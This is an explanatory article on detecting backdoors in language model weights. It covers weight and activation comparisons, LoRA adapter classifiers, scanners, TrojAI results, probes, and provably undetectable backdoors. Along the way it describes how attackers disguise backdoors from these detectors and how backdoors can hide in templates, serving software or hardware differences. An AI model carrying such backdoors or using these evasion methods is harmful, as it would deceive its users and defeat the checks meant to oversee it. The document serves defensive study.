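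They also disguised the code-word whale backdoor from the weight comparison in two ways. In one version, they rearranged the hidden units. In the other, they trained only the matrices that read the model's internal state. This weight comparison uses only the matrices that write to that state, which they left unchanged. The table shows where the first whale-related word appeared in each list.

| Method | Plain backdoor | Telltale words suppressed | Hidden units rearranged | Only reading matrices trained |
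|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output scores (Diff Mining) | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

The plain version almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, yet its output scores on ordinary text still revealed the change. This supports the idea that hidden changes can detectably affect ordinary behaviour, at least for a tester who can read token probabilities. But Petrowitsch and colleagues removed most of this evidence by adding one penalty to the training. The weight comparison still worked on that version but failed on the other two. An attacker who combined the disguises could probably avoid detection by all three methods.

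Rearranging a model's hidden units to disguise changes can itself be suspicious, because an uploader who has only converted the file to 4 bits has no reason to do it. The team could therefore reject a copy with unexplained differences without working out what they do. Understanding the differences matters more when the uploader openly offers a fine-tuned model, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

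For such models, Petrowitsch and colleagues' results also show how easily a harmless change can look like a backdoor. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In one comparison, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the model with the backdoor. The method detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A model fine-tuned to discuss whales for a museum would presumably produce much the same list as the model with the whale backdoor.

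The tests were also easier than a real audit in some respects. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, and the scoring relied on words chosen in advance, which an auditor wouldn't have. If the backdoor made up a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part.

Weight differences can also help a tester find the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token by how strongly it matched the changes in the matrices that read the internal state. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, the trigger's best token came 112th and 811th, behind words from the planted behaviour. The control models had learned to recognise many of the same triggers, so a high rank doesn't show that a word switches anything on. But the tester could try the top candidates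 on both versions, which takes far fewer prompts than trying the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method of getting the model to repeat its training data was much less effective on these models, with no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th.

### Adapters

Many uploaders publish only the weight difference. LoRA stores the change to a matrix as the product of two much smaller ones:

$$
W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{orig}} + BA
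$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full set of changes would contain about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072. The file that holds them, called an adapter, is small enough to share easily, and users combine it with their own copy of the original. A tester who receives an adapter doesn't have to subtract the original weights, because the adapter already specifies the changes.

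Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, found that backdoored adapters tend to concentrate their changes in fewer patterns than clean ones. One measure of this is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, which is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3. They calculated five such measures for each of four matrices in one layer and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They did this separately for three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

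The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored new adapters per family. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate for any one family could still be nearly 6%, or up to 580 false alarms for a website that screened 10,000 clean adapters. The test attacks also used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoned data (1 to 5%) as the training attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the classifier, but an attacker who can run it could adjust an adapter until it passes.

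*Z-PEFT* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training a single detector on a wide mix of datasets, attacks and adapter types. The detector separates clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly when they resemble its training examples, and the paper reports that it also performs well on unfamiliar ones. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

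An uploader can also merge an adapter into the model and publish the result as one file. If the file keeps full precision, subtracting the original weights recovers the adapter's changes, apart from small rounding errors. A tester without the original can't do this.

### What matching weights leave out

Two versions with identical weights can still behave differently if their tokenizers, configuration files or chat templates differ. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model receives. If someone swapped its entries for "not" and "now", the model would process each word as the other and swap them in its output. The configuration file can change how the model tracks word order, or make the software load an adapter on top of the matching weights. Fogel and colleagues' backdoors were entirely in the chat template. Comparing digests of whole GGUF files also checks the template and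 tokenizer settings, which comparing only the tensors would miss.

Some dangers don't depend on the model's behaviour. Microsoft points out that attackers can put ordinary malware in a model file or its accompanying data, so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the right tool for finding it. When the model is part of a larger system, an attacker can also plant conditional instructions in the system's stored memory, a plugin or a tool description. Matsuoka separates these from backdoors in the weights because they leave different evidence and need different defences. If the team's assistant stores notes from old e-mails, one note could contain an instruction that takes effect months later, and comparing weights wouldn't reveal it.

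A backdoor can also depend on the software that runs the model. Serving programs often reorganise a model's calculations to save time. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes backdoors that need both a trigger in the prompt and a particular kind of optimised software. The same models answered normally when run in the standard way, even with the trigger present. The attack worked on seven models with three kinds of optimisation. A tester who used the standard software could therefore send the right trigger and still see nothing wrong.

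Hardware can have a similar effect, because computers round the results of their arithmetic and processors may add the same numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia processor computes about 0.99999994 and another about 0.99999905. Such differences are normally harmless, but Möller and colleagues altered image-recognition models so that a chosen picture received different labels on different processors. They tested three models on five Nvidia devices or configurations. At full precision, the attack succeeded in about 94% or more of attempts for every combination except one, in which the two devices gave identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

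*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrated a comparable effect with a language model that could run commands on a computer. The researchers sent the same greeting to the model on a Mac and on an Nvidia A100. On the Mac, the model opened the Calculator program, while on the A100 it only replied politely. The two copies of the weights had the same SHA-256 digest, and the model contained no instruction to check which device it was on. The researchers had trained the weights to use a tiny difference in how the two processors handle certain numbers.

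In both demonstrations the researchers altered the weights, so a comparison with the untouched original would still have exposed the change. The results matter most to someone who tests a copy on one machine and uses it on another. If the team tests its download on a laptop and then runs it on a server, even the answers to the same e-mails could differ in ways the test didn't reveal.

Weights that match the original exactly also contain any backdoor the original had. To find such a backdoor, the tester has to look for signs of it in a single set of weights.

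## Inspecting weights when the original is unavailable

A tester who wants to compare weights may find that the original's are out of reach. What the tester can do instead depends on why they are missing:

| What the developer did with the original | What the tester may still have |
|---|---|
| Withdrew it | Copies that other people made, and any digests the developer published |
| Never released it | The public model it was trained from, if there was one |
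| Offers it only as an online service | Its outputs |
| Published only a compressed version | Each weight to within a rounding error |

The team would be in the second row if the uploader had quantized a private fine-tuned version of the well-known model.

Without the original, a tester can only judge whether the weights look wrong. No single set of values is right, since training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different weights. The tester has to learn from other models what clean weights look like, and a clean model may happen to look odd. If the original were available, the tester could check for changes directly, because an honest copy should show no difference or only rounding errors. A *reference-free scan*, which searches one model for signs of a backdoor, may also flag a harmless trigger phrase such as "Respond Spanish:". A comparison with the original would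 not flag this phrase, because both versions respond to it in the same way.

### A scanner that needs only the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for a tester who has one model's files and doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to repeat poisoned training examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs, groups those that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, takes the strings from the largest group, and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

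The scanner treats each piece as a candidate trigger, puts it in front of three test prompts, and measures three effects that real triggers had in the backdoored models.

One effect concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. If the candidate has *X* tokens, the whole input has *N*, and *Ā<sub>ij</sub>* is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*, the attention score is:

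$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

A trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the model is now heading for the planted behaviour. The scanner measures this with entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The entropy score averages this over the first *S* tokens of the answer, and a correction penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself:

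$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{correction}
$$

Finally, a trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁ to *b<sub>S</sub>* that the model writes without the candidate, then looks up their probabilities when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the divergence score is:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
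$$

All three scores are lower for a more suspicious candidate. The scanner takes a weighted sum of the scores, averages it over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

The scanner then checks whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed planted phrase, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A working trigger makes the answers nearly identical, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it looks for a candidate that more than doubles the rate of flawed answers.

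The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the hostile phrase and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five missed hostile-phrase models, it ranked fragments of the planted phrase, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on the hostile-phrase models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output, detected between 43% and 92% of the models in each of the three families on which it finished within 24 hours. ICLScan, which needs to know the planted behaviour in advance, detected between 0% and 67% in each of four families. The new scanner detected between 67% and 100% in the same four.

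### How much a clean scan is worth

All 41 hostile-phrase models have the same trigger and planted phrase. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds that backdoor in different models, and gives little indication of how many other kinds it would find. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which favours a method that depends on leaked examples. On backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted in another model, leaked text was a poor guide to the trigger.

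The scanner also relied on some knowledge of the planted behaviours, which were hostile phrases and insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the attention and entropy scores differently for each behaviour and used a separate final test for each. A tester looking for a different behaviour, such as altering payment details, would have to design another test.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 21% on that rate. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

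Those 13 models also went through only the fixed-phrase test. The code test may raise more false alarms because it uses just 20 prompts. If a clean model writes insecure code 15% of the time, and does so on three of the 20 prompts without a candidate, a candidate must produce at least seven insecure answers to exceed double that rate. A string with no effect would do this about 2% of the time, and at least one of ten such strings would do it about 20% of the time if their results were independent. The real figure could be lower, since every candidate is tested on the same prompts and the results are therefore not independent. A tester could tell whether a positive result is real by repeating the test on a few hundred new prompts.

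If the team initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and any backdoor would resemble the hostile-phrase ones, a clean scan lowers that chance to between 0.12% and 0.16%, depending on the false-alarm rate. As with an unsuccessful search for the trigger, a clean result is no evidence against kinds of backdoor that the scanner can't detect. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, an alarm would raise the chance from 1% to only about 4%, but the scanner also supplies the suspicious string, which the team can test directly.

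Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and acknowledge that attackers can use triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise copies of its own model. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, began in 2020 and tested many backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted their detectors as software, and the test staff ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

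The teams settled on two main approaches. Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and adjusts a trial trigger step by step until the model produces that output. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input. For example, if a backdoor makes a classifier assign every triggered input to one category, the classifier has to accept a much wider range of inputs for that category. In many networks, this leaves unusually large positive weights in the part of the last layer that represents the category.

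One team trained a linear classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models, after selecting the 25 most informative tensors and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. To measure how much a reference model helps, the team ran the classifier with and without first subtracting the reference model's weights. The scores below are AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

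| Type of model | Reference subtracted | No reference | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Trial-and-error learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Trial-and-error learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

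Weight analysis can work well without the original model, but only after training on models much like the suspect one. In round 13, it did little better than guessing, while trigger inversion scored highest, at 0.93. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance how well weight analysis would work.

Results for large language models were much worse. In an October 2024 round with models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6. An earlier language-model round had produced several perfect scores, but it contained only 12 models. Reese and colleagues explain that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large networks. Trigger inversion also gets harder, because a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs to work backwards from, while a film-review classifier has only two.

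The programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion weights, so its results don't apply directly to the team's 8-billion-weight copy. Reese and colleagues also warn that quantization can change the weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one. A detector trained on full-precision models might therefore misjudge a 4-bit file that has no backdoor.

Clean models caused many false alarms because they learn shortcuts of their own. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may react to grass as if it were a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Without the original model, it may be impossible to tell whether somebody planted a weakness, but a dangerous weakness is a reason to reject the model either way.

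Some teams also worked on the hardest case, in which the tester has one model and little or no data. In one of the most successful methods, researchers trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compared the students with it statistically. Backdoored models differed from their students in ways that clean models did not, presumably because the students had never seen the trigger.

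### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the model

A detector's success on a test collection can depend heavily on how the collection's designers made the backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) kept the backdoors the same and varied how intensely they trained them. They tested three detectors on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using three types of trigger and two tasks, sentiment and hate speech classification, for a total of 18 combinations.

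In 12 of the 18 combinations, very gentle and very intense training both made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did. The detection rate of a classifier trained on weight statistics dropped from 100% to 0% on the hate-speech models. The same three methods had detected 69% to 81% of backdoored models in a standard TrojAI collection.

Trigger inversion failed for two different reasons. It searches for a string with a low loss, meaning one that reliably produces the attacker's chosen output. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the true trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after ordinary training but about 5.0 after gentle training, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. Intense training made the model respond so specifically to the exact trigger that testing nearby strings did not help guide the search towards it. The weight classifier failed because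 intense training had moved the weights far outside the range of its training examples.

These were small classifiers, but TrojAI's larger tests support the same conclusion. Reese and colleagues found that detectors usually worked on familiar model designs and datasets but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

Less reliable backdoors were barely harder to detect in question-answering models, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In large language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors gave widely varying results on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst did little better than chance. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an attacker. If it works 30% of the time and the attacker sends ten e-mails, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, provided the attempts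 are independent.

Neither study tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Its developers trained their models until the backdoors were fully learned, so its performance on gently trained models is uncertain.

### Activation probes

A tester can also use a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether the backdoor is active while the model runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed such probes could accurately separate normal from triggered behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* models, but object that the method needs prompts that set off the backdoor.

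Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 language models with known backdoors. They calculated the average activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, μ<sub>trig</sub>, and for all other inputs, μ<sub>other</sub>. A new input with activations *a* then gets the score:

$$
\text{score} = (\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \cdot a
$$

A high score means the activations point in the same direction as those of known triggered inputs. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fifth layer, which suggests that the model detects the trigger early and carries the information to later layers.

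Accuracy depended strongly on the planted behaviour. The probes were almost perfect when the training examples always put the planted output directly after the trigger, but AUCs were around 0.8 when the output came at a random later point. Many backdoors of the second kind also worked less reliably, which may explain part of the difference.

Reese and colleagues needed labelled examples of triggered inputs to build these probes, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. They also tried an unsupervised method, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features. In a model with the trigger word "playfully", they could not identify any feature that belonged to the backdoor.

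Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, a probe can detect a trigger only when an input contains it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it beforehand. If only one input in 100,000 contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of ordinary inputs, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The team could accept this if an alarm only meant that a person read the e-mail, but probably not if it blocked the message.

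### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. An inspector who recognised the signature checker could spot the signature backdoor described earlier, but Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight and all the training data. They call this *white-box undetectability*.

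It applies to a simple network with random features. The network compares an input *x* with *m* random vectors *g<sub>i</sub>*, applies a cosine to each result and adds the results up:

$$
h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big) \right)
$$

Here ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training sets only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, while the vectors *g<sub>i</sub>* and offsets *b<sub>i</sub>* stay at their random starting values. The sign of the weighted sum determines the answer, such as "approve" or "reject".

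The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and chooses every *g<sub>i</sub>* so that ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *k*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If the value in one cosine's inner brackets was 0.1, for example, the cosine was 0.81. After a shift of 3.5 the value is 3.6 and the cosine is −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does the sum:

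$$
h(x + k) = -h(x)
$$

The attacker can therefore reverse the decision on almost any input by adding *k*, which changes only a small part of it.

An inspector who knew *k* could expose the backdoor at once by calculating ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *k*⟩ and finding only half-integers. But the vectors show this pattern only in the direction of *k* and otherwise look random. Detecting whether such a direction exists is at least as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, so an efficient scanner that reliably detected the backdoor would also break lattice-based cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks that use another common type of unit, which relies on a different hardness assumption.

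The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so they could prove that they ran the right training program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together. This in effect gives the inspector back a baseline for the part of the network that the attacker would otherwise control.

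The construction has other weaknesses. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get *k*. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. If the lattice assumption holds, the theorem shows that no efficient scanner can work for every kind of network. It doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model, because developers train all the layers of those models.

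### Extending the result with obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks from any training procedure, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private training data.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. With this form, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

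Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor as follows. Let *G* be a function that turns a 128-bit secret into 256 bits that look random, which cryptographers can build from a one-way function. An honest network could contain a useless check that reads a possible secret *s* from the input and compares *G*(*s*) with a stored random number *r*. There are 2¹²⁸ possible secrets and 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *r*, so the chance that any secret passes the check is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Removing the check would therefore almost certainly not change what the network does, and the obfuscation hides whether the check is there. The attacker chooses a secret *s*\* and stores *r* = *G*(*s*\*). This number also looks random, so an inspector can't tell the working check from the useless one.

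For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide the secret in ordinary text, and they assume a suitable one exists. Unlike their version for classifiers, the language-model version does not stop someone who has seen a trigger from making others.

The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. An obfuscated network would also look nothing like a normal open model, whose layers have a published layout. If the team's file had turned out to be an unintelligible circuit instead of a standard 8-billion-weight model, the team could have rejected it for that reason alone. The result would matter more if companies routinely delivered obfuscated models, because full access to the weights would then help customers detect a backdoor no better than outputs alone.

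### Substitutes for the original

Since a scan of the available weights can't settle whether they differ from the original, the tester should look for any surviving information about the original. If the developer withdrew the model but its published digest survives, any file that matches the digest is a copy of the original, and the tester can use it for a full comparison.

Without a usable digest, the tester can compare copies from different uploaders. In the simple 4-bit format described earlier, rounding moves a weight by at most about half the scaling factor, so two honest copies with a scaling factor of 0.01 should differ by no more than about 0.01 in any weight, apart from extreme values that the format cuts off. The earlier example of a small but dangerous edit changed a weight from 0 to 0.05, which would be easy to detect because it is five times that limit. More elaborate formats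 don't always round to the nearest value, so the tester would have to work out the limit for each one.

Agreement between copies is good evidence only if the uploaders obtained the original separately. If they all converted the same tampered file, their copies will agree and share the backdoor.

If the developer published only a compressed version, the tester can use the same arithmetic to check whether each weight of a supposed full-precision copy lies within the rounding error of the published value. This rules out large changes to any weight, but an attacker could still adjust billions of weights slightly. If the candidate is supposed to be a copy of the compressed release, that release is the original, and the tester can compare the two directly.

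When the original was a private fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester can subtract the public model's weights instead. The difference then includes legitimate fine-tuning as well as anything hidden, but it still narrows the search, because the tester can skip any layers that match the public model exactly. In TrojAI, subtracting a reference model raised a detector's AUC for question answering from 0.90 to 0.97, but that detector had learned from many labelled examples what a suspicious difference looked like. Another fine-tuned version of the same public model is usually a worse substitute, because its own fine-tuning also affects the difference.

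If the developer still offers the original as an online service, the tester can compare the two versions only by their outputs, which limits the search for an unknown trigger. But the service can make a scan more useful, because the tester can send the scanner's ten possible triggers to both versions. A string that changes the behavior of both in the same way is probably a harmless switch or a fault of the original. If it changes only the candidate's behavior, that is strong evidence of tampering, provided that the service doesn't filter its inputs or add hidden instructions.

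A digital signature proves that someone with the private key approved a particular file. It lets users detect changes made to the file after signing, but it doesn't protect them against a dishonest signer, a stolen key or a backdoor that the developer unknowingly introduced through training data. If the unknown uploader had signed the team's copy, the team could confirm that the file came from that uploader but would learn nothing about the model's behaviour.

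### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that what remains is clean. For some tasks, however, a user can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without the need to see them.

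The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Take a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* (keeping only the remainder after division by *n*) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and computes:

$$
C(x, +, y) = P\big(P(x, +, u),\, +,\, P(y, -, u)\big)
$$

With *n* = 100, *x* = 20, *y* = 30 and *u* = 57, the inner steps give 77 and 73. Their sum is 150, which is 50 modulo 100, the correct answer. The program never receives the original question, so it doesn't matter whether it would get that question wrong. A random *u* may still lead to an error, but the user can repeat the calculation with other random values of *u* and take the most common answer.

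Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To predict the output at an input *x*\*, the user picks two random points on a line through *x*\*, gets the model's predictions there and extrapolates to *x*\*. If the model predicts 9 at position 4 and 13 at position 6, the extrapolated prediction at position 10 is 21. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own looks like a random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs rarely affects the median.

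The earlier defence, which averages the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of an input, fails if an attacker has corrupted all the nearby inputs. This method avoids that weakness because it queries the model across the whole range of inputs. It also needs no access to the weights, so it works even against backdoors that no inspector could find.

The basic version requires a very accurate model. To guarantee predictions within δ of the right value, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on almost all random inputs, where *n* is now the number of input variables. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing predictions within $100 requires a model that is accurate to within half a cent. A second version tolerates larger errors, but only if the noise in the true values is harmless.

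The guarantees also require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The user must also know how the inputs are distributed. The user can easily check the model's average accuracy with random samples, but generally has to assume that the task has the right structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable.

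Nobody knows how to work out the right reply to one e-mail from a model's replies to random other e-mails, so the team can't use this method to remove a backdoor from its e-mail assistant.

The team can still limit what a backdoor could do. Matsuoka notes that an agent without permission to delete protected data cannot delete it on its own, and that a model running on an isolated machine cannot send data out. He recommends enforcing such limits outside the model, where a trigger can't switch them off. They would work even if the backdoor were undetectable, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from drafting a misleading reply for a person to send.
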